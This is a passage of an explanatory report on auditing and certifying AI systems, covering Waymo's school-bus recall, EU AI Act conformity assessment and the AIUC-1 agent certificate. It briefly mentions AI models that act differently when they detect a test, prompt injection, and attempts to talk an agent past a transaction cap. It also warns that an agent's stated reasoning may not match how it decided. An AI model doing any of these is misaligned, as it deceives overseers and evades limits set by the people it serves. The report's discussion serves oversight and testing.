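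The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles and also found fewer crashes. Waymo's cars had a police-reportable crash rate 68% below that of human drivers and an injury crash rate 81% below (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). The results for police-reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25 million miles.

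Waymo's crash rate was already low before TÜV SÜD audited its safety-case program. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Waymo's researchers that found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, almost the same reduction as today's. The audits therefore can't explain how the rate became low, but they may help Waymo keep it low as it grows.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

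The rule of three assumes independent trials, and repeated tests of the same software are often nothing of the kind. Suppose the 30,000 encounters with a school bus consist of 300 situations, each repeated 100 times. If the car does the same thing at every repetition, the auditor has only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. On the road, every car with the same software shares the same faults. (Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, so that even varied trials can mislead.)

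A clean record also applies only to conditions like those in which the cars earned it. Waymo notes that the cities in its data get no appreciable snow. Its comparison covers only surface streets, because it has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical test. It began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. By June 2026 it had issued two more recalls. It issued one because cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, according to NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, and the other because cars could enter closed freeway construction zones. A low average crash rate on dry city streets gave little assurance about either problem.

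The third difficulty is that Waymo keeps changing the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have to leave one release unchanged for about 16 months to drive 275 million miles on it. The same problem affects any certificate that stays valid for years, as certificates under EU law can.

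Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, arguing that smaller samples have less statistical power and that researchers do the same when they study automatic braking. This is reasonable for judging whether Waymo's service has been safer than human driving so far. To judge a new release, Waymo relies on its safety case and pre-deployment tests. Much of the old evidence usually still applies because an update leaves most of the software unchanged, but engineers have to know which parts of the car's behaviour the update could affect, and in August 2025 Waymo's engineers missed one.

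### The school-bus recall

Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. This had caused no known trouble with school buses until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a car that had stopped for a school bus could now calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the red lights were still flashing. Tests before the release could have correctly shown that the cars stayed stopped, but those results would have been out of date by the time the new software reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

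Waymo dates the first known case of one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus to 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

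The school district in Austin, Texas, had by then documented 19 violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo reassured the district about its software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused and said it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers.

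But the violations continued. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported 24 in Austin by 20 January, while Education Week (2026) reported 23 there and nine in Atlanta. The Atlanta count goes back to May 2025, before the release that Waymo blames, so a single fault may not explain every case.

At least one of the later incidents happened differently. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, which has not yet determined the cause. Six vehicles passed the bus during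 that stop, and the report describes only the Waymo as self-driving.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether the fix was adequate, into 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the date on which Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The rate per school bus encounter may still have fallen a good deal, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period since the fix is much longer. Outsiders cannot calculate this rate because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March.

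### Whether the audits covered the failures

According to Waymo, TÜV SÜD's audit of the safety-case program covered how the company writes and manages its arguments for safety, not how the cars behave around school buses. The audit may well have been under way while the faulty release was on the road, since it took several months and Waymo announced the result in November 2025, but an auditor who reads policies and interviews staff would not see a car pull away from a bus. The recall is therefore no evidence that TÜV SÜD did its job badly. An audit that sampled individual hazards and asked for new evidence after each release would have had a better chance of catching the fault, if its sample included school buses.

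The remote-assistance audit is more relevant to the incident of 12 January, because it covered the training and practice of the people who respond to the cars' requests for help. One wrong answer does not prove that the training was poor, since people make mistakes even in well-run operations. The error rate matters more, but Waymo's announcement does not report one. If an auditor had put 300 varied questions to the workers and got no wrong answers, it could have said, by the rule of three, that the rate was probably below 1%. Waymo also says that the car "does not rely solely" on what the remote worker tells it. In Austin, however, the car stopped correctly, requested help, and drove on after the wrong answer.

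TÜV SÜD's first-responder review did test how Waymo's cars respond to officers. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame six days earlier. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a car had tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. TÜV SÜD's tests are relevant to the San Francisco incident, but they were almost two years old by the time of the ban and took place on a closed course, before Waymo offered freeway rides in California.

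School-bus cameras, news reports, Waymo's own monitoring and government agencies revealed these failures. Similar problems in construction zones had already led to a restriction and corrective measures in May, and Waymo began gradually resuming freeway rides in late July. This time it has suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets. California will keep its ban until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo therefore has a strong commercial reason to fix the fault, whereas an employer in New York can keep using a hiring tool no matter how low its published ratio is.

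## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to show that the system meets certain requirements before it goes on the market or into use. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, education and credit, the provider does the checking itself, without an outside examiner.

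These duties can't yet be judged by their results. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first of them to December 2027. But the Act borrows its method from EU product law, which has a long record with outside assessors. One of them approved a breast implant manufacturer that was secretly filling its products with industrial silicone.

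### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires a third party to assess, such as a lift or a medical device.

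A provider may claim an exemption for its Annex III system by arguing that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, but nobody has to approve the reasoning in advance. Employers in New York have similar freedom to decide whether the hiring law covers their tools. The Act is stricter in that a system that profiles people can't be exempted. Larch's loan-scoring program profiles people by evaluating their finances, so it is high-risk regardless of Larch's own assessment.

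### Larch's route through Article 43

If Larch wants to sell its credit-scoring program to a bank in the EU once the rules apply, Article 43 determines which assessment procedure it must use. Credit scoring comes under point 5 of Annex III, and for points 2 to 8 the Act prescribes internal control, a procedure that "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". Larch may still pay for a voluntary audit, but no notified body can give it a certificate under the Act, because member states designate such bodies for only one area of Annex III, biometrics.

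Internal control consists of three checks, all of which Larch carries out:

1. Its quality management system (its procedures for design, testing, data, record-keeping and complaints) meets Article 17 of the Act.
2. Its technical documentation shows that the program meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
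3. The way it really designed the program, and the way it plans to monitor it after sale, match the documentation.

The technical documentation is what an outsider would review if the assessment involved one. It describes the program and its purpose, the training data, the tests and their results, the known risks and the plan for monitoring. Small companies may use a shorter form.

The Act requires Larch to look for biases in its data that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them, but it doesn't specify how good the results must be. No article sets an acceptable gap between men's and women's rejection rates, for example, so Larch makes that judgement itself.

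New York's auditors lacked data on applicants' race, a problem the Act handles better. A provider may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when it strictly needs the data to detect and correct bias. One condition is that no other party may access the data, which could hinder an outside auditor whom Larch hires voluntarily.

When the checks are complete, Larch draws up an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the program meets the Act's requirements. Someone at Larch signs it and gives their name and position. Larch then adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods sold in Europe. A program sold as software carries a digital mark that users can find through its interface. Larch must register itself and the program in the EU database before it may sell the program. It must keep the declaration and the file for ten years.

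If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the CE mark. Larch's mark has no number, so the bank can tell that it is the maker's own declaration. Before using a credit-scoring system, the bank must also do its own assessment of the effects on people's fundamental rights and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products already on sale.

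Larch's declaration has no expiry date, but a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change that Larch did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the program's intended purpose. Larch would need a new assessment if it adapted the program to score prospective tenants, but not if it retrained the program every quarter in a way that the original file described. For updates between these cases, Larch has to predict what the update will do, and Waymo's engineers got such a prediction wrong before the school-bus recall.

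### When a notified body is needed

| System | Procedure | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (including hiring, education and credit) | Internal control | Never |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | Provider chooses internal control or outside assessment | Optional |
| Other high-risk biometrics | Outside assessment under Annex VII | Required |
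| AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | The procedure in that product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Depends on the product's law and, in some cases, on the use of standards |
| AI in cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery | That sector's law; Article 43 doesn't apply | Depends on that law |

The biometric category covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. It excludes a phone that checks its owner's face, because the phone only confirms that someone is who they claim to be.

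A company whose cameras pick out banned fans at a football stadium may have to use Annex VII. If so, it can choose any notified body designated for such systems. The notified body examines the company's quality management system and the technical file. It can demand further evidence, and must run tests itself if the company's tests don't satisfy it. It gets access to the training and test data where relevant, and to the trained model as a last resort. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate for up to four years (five for AI in regulated products), and can renew it after a reassessment. While the certificate is valid, the notified body audits the quality system periodically and may test the AI system again. It can also suspend or withdraw the certificate.

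The provider can't choose its assessor if the system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions. The market surveillance authority then acts as the notified body, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*. The Digital Omnibus made another exception for companies that build a system on their own general-purpose AI model, and for AI in very large online platforms. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the European Commission, which gives the work to a notified body that the provider pays directly.

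Notified bodies may not design, market or use the systems they assess, or advise on them. Some of New York's auditors advise on the systems they audit, which this rule would prohibit.

For AI in regulated products, the Act relies on laws that mostly predate it. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the procedures that each of these laws allows. In some, an outsider examines a specimen of the product but never audits the manufacturer's quality system. That may be enough for a pressure vessel, but Jacobs and colleagues argue that it is not enough for AI, because a system may behave unpredictably or change as it learns, and much then depends on how the manufacturer responds.

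The Commission's first draft of the Omnibus would have added the quality audit but dropped the separate checks on the AI system. Jacobs and colleagues objected that some products would get only an audit of procedures. The final law, which appeared a week after their article, requires both the quality audit and the separate checks.

Another gap remains for custom-made medical devices. Most of them, even those in high-risk classes, need no third-party assessment under medical-device law. An AI safety component in such a device is therefore not high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply to it.

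Manufacturers of some products, including certain toys, can avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that they keep this option when they add AI to the product, provided they also follow harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission explains that it reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it doesn't.

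The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, and a standard might specify how to measure accuracy and what to record. Larch could prove in some other way that its program is accurate enough, but that means more work and less certainty, so most companies will probably follow the standard. Providers of biometric systems have an even greater incentive, because following the standards in full allows them to avoid using a notified body.

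The people who write the standards therefore have considerable power over what the law means in practice. In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (2025), a position paper for Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, Berendt, Danos and colleagues object that large companies dominate the committees, while civil-society groups and academics often attend only as observers. Neither the European Parliament nor member states can veto a standard, but they can lodge a formal objection with the Commission.

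### The position in December 2026

The Omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements. The Commission must write equivalent requirements for machinery into the sector's own law, to apply by August 2028.

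Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If Larch starts selling version 4.1 in November 2027, it can keep selling that version for years without any assessment. The exemption also gives Larch a reason to avoid major improvements to the program.

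The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management systems, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 covers how a provider runs its organisation, not whether its system is accurate or robust. It can't by itself allow the stadium company to avoid a notified body, because that option requires standards for the system's own requirements, in Articles 8 to 15. (A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a better-known international standard for managing AI, doesn't open that route either.)

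Certifiers have begun to qualify as assessors. DEKRA, a German testing company, says it was the first to gain accreditation for biometric systems under the Act, from the Dutch accreditation council. On 24 March, its British competitor BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the same council. To become a notified body, an accredited company also needs a national authority to designate it and notify the Commission, and some countries were still setting up the process for this. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026) reports that when Germany's law implementing the Act passed the upper house in July, the association of TÜV testing companies called for notification procedures to be set up quickly.

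The Omnibus temporarily lets notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, if earlier reviews have confirmed certain aspects of the bodies' independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, six months before the rules for those products take effect.

### For and against self-assessment

The EU relied on providers to assess their own systems mainly because there were too few outside assessors. The Act's preamble says that existing certifiers have more experience with product safety than with the risks AI poses to people's rights, and that outside assessment should therefore stay limited "at least in an initial phase". The stopgap for notified bodies suggests that the shortage was real. If every hiring tool and credit score had needed a certificate in 2026, providers would have faced long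 waits or hurried reviews by inexperienced assessors.

Cost is a weaker argument. In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that verifying a high-risk system worth about €170,000 would cost €3,000 to €7,500, or 2% to 4% of the price. Most companies can afford that, though real assessments may cost far more than this early estimate, and delay can hurt a small company more than the fee.

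Providers also know their systems best, and they remain responsible for what they declare. A provider that breaks the rules for high-risk systems risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). But the threat of a fine deters violations only if somebody checks for them, and New York's enforcement of its hiring law is a discouraging precedent.

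Berendt and colleagues want outside audits to be compulsory for all high-risk systems, with repeat audits as the systems change and a central register of results. They argue that self-certification is least suitable in the areas where the Act relies on it most, such as employment, education and law enforcement, because mistakes there affect people's rights. They also point to harms that outsiders had to uncover, including those from a welfare-fraud detection system in Rotterdam that disproportionately targeted people on low incomes.

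That example supports outside scrutiny in general more than it supports notified bodies. The Rotterdam authorities had not hired the journalists who brought the system's workings to public attention. A certifier under contract has better access to the system but more reason to keep its client happy. Berendt and colleagues partly allow for this by counting journalists, academics and affected communities as third parties alongside accredited assessors. Their other main example, the lawsuit against Workday, is weaker than they suggest. In the 2025 ruling they cite, the court let applicants pursue age discrimination claims as a group but did not find that the software had discriminated.

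Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection can't establish whether a changing system complies, so somebody has to monitor both the system and its provider over time. Annex VII provides for this through periodic audits. Under internal control, the provider must monitor its own system after sale, but no outsider regularly checks that it does.

Both groups have some interest in the answer. Two of the nine people who wrote the Weizenbaum paper work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a company that assesses technology, and Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which examines the assessors. Neither group promises too much, though. Berendt and colleagues accept that an outside audit can't guarantee safety.

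Article 43(6) allows the Commission to later extend all or part of the Annex VII procedure to the other areas of Annex III without a new act of Parliament. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. How well internal control has worked will be hard to judge unless authorities inspect a good sample of self-assessed systems, because providers have little reason to report their own non-compliance.

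### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants. EU law required it to use a notified body, and in 1997 it chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier unrelated to the TÜV SÜD that audited Waymo. TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system and later approved the implants' design file, which specified a medical-grade gel. But PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone.

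TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and January 2006, and announced every visit in advance. They did not examine its business records or have any implants tested. PIP's staff could therefore hide the industrial silicone and show the auditors paperwork that matched the approved design. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted deceiving the auditors.

French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then some 300,000 to 400,000 women around the world had PIP implants. In 2013 a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison. PIP had gone into liquidation, so many of the women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland, which said it was also a victim of the fraud.

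One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued in Germany for €40,000. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what a notified body has to do. In February 2017, in case C-219/15, it held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the body must take all the steps needed to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients. Whether a patient can claim damages from a negligent body depends on national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim.

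In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that ruling in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris Court of Appeal, which found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. Part of the argument concerned PIP's purchasing records, which could have revealed that the company was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. The French and German results are compatible in principle with the EU court's ruling, because it left national courts to decide what the certifier should have noticed and who could sue.

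### What carries over to AI

A notified body for AI could be deceived in much the same way. The provider chooses it, pays it and writes the file it reads. A dishonest provider could submit one version of a system and sell another, and swapping software, unlike swapping silicone, leaves no drums of material for an inspector to find.

Annex VII gives assessors strong powers to test the system and see the data, but it doesn't require surprise visits. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, adopted after the scandal, requires at least one unannounced audit every five years, with tests on samples. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement for the stadium company.

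Some forms of cheating would be easier to catch in software. PIP could make good implants one week and bad ones the next, so a test of one implant was weak evidence about the others. Copies of the same version of a program are identical, so an assessor could record a digital fingerprint of the version it tested and compare it with the one a customer is running, at very little cost.

Honest mistakes are harder to find in AI than in implants. A chemist can test whether a gel is the approved one, but an assessor has no comparable test for whether Larch's program is fair, because the answer depends on the criterion of fairness used. Such mistakes are probably a more common problem than fraud, and the PIP case is of little help in understanding them.

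The ruling on liability may carry over in part. The EU Court of Justice relied on the purpose of medical-device law, which was to protect patients. The AI Act's stated purposes include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, so a fan whom the stadium's cameras wrongly identify could argue that the notified body's work was meant to protect people like him. Whether he receives compensation would again depend on national law. Someone would be able to pay it, because the Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state assumes liability or does the assessment itself.

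A woman whom Larch's program wrongly turns away could sue Larch or the bank, and Jacobs and colleagues point out that a CE mark doesn't protect a company from product liability. But she would have no notified body to sue, so if Larch went bankrupt, as PIP did, no certifier would help compensate her.

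## ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates

No notified body can certify Larch's credit-scoring program under the EU AI Act, but Larch can buy a voluntary certificate to show banks. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, based on an international management-system standard from 2023, covers how a company runs its AI work. AIUC-1, a private standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, adds tests of a particular AI agent. An agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as sending emails or issuing refunds. AIUC also insures such agents.

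### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

To conform to ISO/IEC 42001, a company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibility for AI, and assess both the risks of its systems and their possible effects on individuals and society. It must then address the risks, keep records, audit itself, report the results to senior managers and correct any problems.

The company decides which of its activities the management system covers. Larch could include credit scoring and leave out a troublesome fraud detector, as long as it documents the scope.

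Larch also chooses its controls, which are specific measures to address its risks. It checks its choice against an annex to the standard, which lists 38 controls for areas such as data quality, testing and reporting concerns. It then writes a "statement of applicability" that gives a reason for every control it includes or leaves out. An auditor can reject a poor reason, but two certified companies may still have quite different controls.

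The standard sets no limits on performance. Suppose Larch discovers the 12-point gap between its program's rejection rates for creditworthy women and men. It has to assess the gap, but against criteria for acceptable risk that it wrote itself. If it records the gap, explains why it accepts it and gets the right manager to sign, it may well conform to the standard.

### The audit cycle

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads Larch's documents and judges whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to find out whether Larch does what its documents describe and whether the system works. Larch must correct any serious failing before it gets a certificate, and someone outside the audit team decides whether to grant it.

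The certificate lasts up to three years. The certifier returns at least once each calendar year for a surveillance audit, which is shorter than the first audit. Larch needs a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. Larch might release a dozen versions of its program in that time, but the certificate stays valid because it doesn't depend on any one version.

Since 2025, certifiers have also had a standard specific to AI, ISO/IEC 42006. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from Estonia's standards body, explains that the standard adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 so that certifiers are competent to assess organisations that develop, deploy or offer AI. For example, American, Dutch and British bodies have accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. These checks make it less likely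 that an incompetent auditor will approve Larch's procedures, but they don't require anyone to measure the program's errors.

### A certificate line by line

ISO/IEC 17021-1 prescribes most of what a certificate must contain. An invented one for Larch might read as follows.

| Line on the certificate | What it attests | What a bank might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Larch Ltd, head office | The certifier audited this company at this site | The audit also covered Larch's contractors, or the bank's own use of the program |
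| Conforms to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Larch's management system met the standard's requirements | The program is accurate, fair or lawful |
| Scope: development and support of credit-scoring software | The audit covered these activities | Every Larch product is covered |
| Statement of applicability, version 3 | Larch chose its controls and gave reasons | Larch uses all 38 controls |
| Valid 1 June 2026 to 31 May 2029 | Larch keeps the certificate for three years if it passes the yearly audits | Somebody tested the version now on sale |
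| Names of the certifier and the accreditation body | An authority has found the certifier competent and impartial | The authority has approved Larch |

The second line is the easiest to misread. ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits companies from putting a management-system mark on a product, or using it in any other way that suggests the product itself conforms. A salesperson who tells a bank that Larch is "ISO certified for AI" hasn't obviously broken that rule, but the bank may still wrongly believe that the product itself conforms.

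Some advocates of certification share this concern. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, published through the Digital Trust Council, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) propose independent certification but argue that a sound process doesn't establish a good outcome. They want certificates to depend on how a system affects people after deployment. They also describe a dilemma for honest companies. A company that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a list of them, while a rival that discloses little avoids that exposure. Certification could solve this by giving buyers assurance about a system without exposing every flaw, but only if the certifier has examined what buyers care about.

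### An early test of procedural review

A review of procedures can still uncover problems that a product test would miss. Kim and colleagues built an assessment method in which an outsider interviews the people who commissioned, built and use a system, and collects its data, code and documents. The outsider then grades the process and outcome of each stage from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

They tried it on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private company, which had already abandoned it. They interviewed four employees and learned that managers had pushed for the tool partly to show that the company was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The team behind the tool had not properly consulted the intended users, and a designer said they were "building something that no one was asking for". The other system, still in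 testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people there. One of them, who used the system, wanted to know how it affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out.

These discoveries are useful, and testing the tagging tool's accuracy would not have revealed that nobody wanted it. But the trial is weak evidence for the method as a whole. The researchers collected no data, performance figures or documents from either system, so they barely tested the part that grades outcomes. They used interviews about the tagging tool to help design the grading scheme, then applied the scheme to the same tool. They also had no comparison group, so a competent consultant might have found as much without the method.

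Kim and colleagues then gave six experts a ten-minute presentation of the method and asked for their opinions. Most thought it sound and usable, though one called it too high-level and another could not imagine any past employer submitting to third-party assurance. The researchers had found the experts through their own contacts and referrals. Even if six randomly chosen experts all agreed on a point, as many as 39% of experts in the field could disagree with it, at the 95% confidence level (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. The accounting firm PwC, which could gain from a market for such reviews, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

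### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC-1 is closer to the product. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the standard's requirements. There are 51 in force, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Six of them require outside experts to test the agent, at least every three months, for:

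- resistance to deliberate attack, including "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read
- harmful outputs, such as offensive content, high-risk advice, bias and deception
- outputs outside the agent's intended purpose
- further risks that the company has identified for this agent
- invented facts, known as hallucinations
- misuse of the agent's tools, such as an unauthorised payment

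Most of the other 45 concern safeguards, policies and records. Suppose Larch builds an agent that answers borrowers' questions and may waive a late fee of up to $50. An auditor would check that Larch has restricted the agent to approved tools, capped its transactions and logged its actions. A tester would then try to talk the agent into waiving $500 or revealing another customer's debts. The test matters because an agent can get around a limit that appears to be configured correctly.

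AIUC advises banks to rely on logs of what an agent did rather than on the agent's account of its reasoning, which may not match how it reached a decision. This is sensible advice for auditors too. If an agent waived $500 and later explained that the customer had qualified, an auditor could check the log to see whether the agent had looked up the customer's record.

An agent that passes every test can still fail in use. By the rule of three, an agent that resists 300 varied and independent attempts could fail up to ten times a day if it faces 1,000 similar attempts daily. The actual number may be higher, because real attackers learn from failure and try something new.

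The tests cover bias as one kind of harmful output, and the standard suggests measuring harmful outputs with benchmarks such as ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups. Such a benchmark can show whether an agent produces or tolerates slurs, but it would not find the 12-point gap in Larch's scoring program. Larch could ask for a test for that gap under the heading of risks specific to its agent, if it had already identified the problem.

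Some safeguards that a buyer might take for granted are optional, including an alert that sends high-risk outputs to a person for review and a way for users to stop or redirect the agent. The requirements also depend on the agent. According to *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint, an internal agent with little access to data needs fewer controls than one that talks to customers and handles sensitive records. Two companies may therefore hold the same certificate after very different examinations.

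The certificate lasts 12 months but lapses unless the agent is tested every quarter. For a product that changes often, this is much better than a three-year certificate, though Larch could still replace the underlying AI model the day after a test. AIUC-1 requires Larch to test and approve significant changes internally, so a buyer may be relying on Larch's word for up to three months. AIUC recommends that banks reassess a system when its model, instructions, tools or permissions change in a way that could alter the risk. A bank that connects Larch's agent to its own payment system has made such a change and shouldn't expect Larch's certificate to cover the result.

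### Who does the work

An outside auditor checks the company's controls, and AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews both sets of results, and issues the certificate. BSI, for instance, audits only the operational controls. AIUC also accredits the auditors, whereas independent national bodies accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Zeltser concludes that calling AIUC-1 a "standard" rests on AIUC's own authority. Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the company seeking the certificate decides what counts as one and which agent to submit. The company also picks its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business.

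AIUC's advisory role deserves more attention, because AIUC also tests and certifies the agents it helps to improve. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), from the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, describes a four-step process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the company's safeguards, help to fill them, and test the agent, and then the auditor carries out the full audit. Schellman stresses that it acts only as an independent assessor and never as an adviser.

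Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier may not act as a consultant on the management systems it certifies. The EU AI Act has a similar rule for notified bodies. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article about voluntary commitments by AI developers, Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), writes that a firm's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if it helped to design the controls it reviews. She was not writing about AIUC, but her point applies to it. In AIUC's defence, its help may make agents safer, and a small company may have nobody else to ask.

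Sellers and buyers of the certificate often claim more for it than AIUC does. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for accountants, announced that its certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes work. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety. It also warned that widespread reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". The warning is to AIUC's credit, since it could become one of those providers.

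### Pairing AIUC-1 with SOC 2

Many software companies already have a SOC 2 report, which business customers often ask for before they hand over data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. Licensed accountants use them to assess an organisation's controls over its information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Every SOC 2 examination covers security, and the company may add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. In a type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls are well designed on a given date. In a type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or 12 months.

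A SOC 2 examination produces an accountant's opinion, not a certificate. A type 2 report describes each test and lists each time a control failed, so a careful buyer learns more from it than from a one-page certificate. But the examination doesn't require the accountant to test an AI agent by attacking it or to count the facts it makes up.

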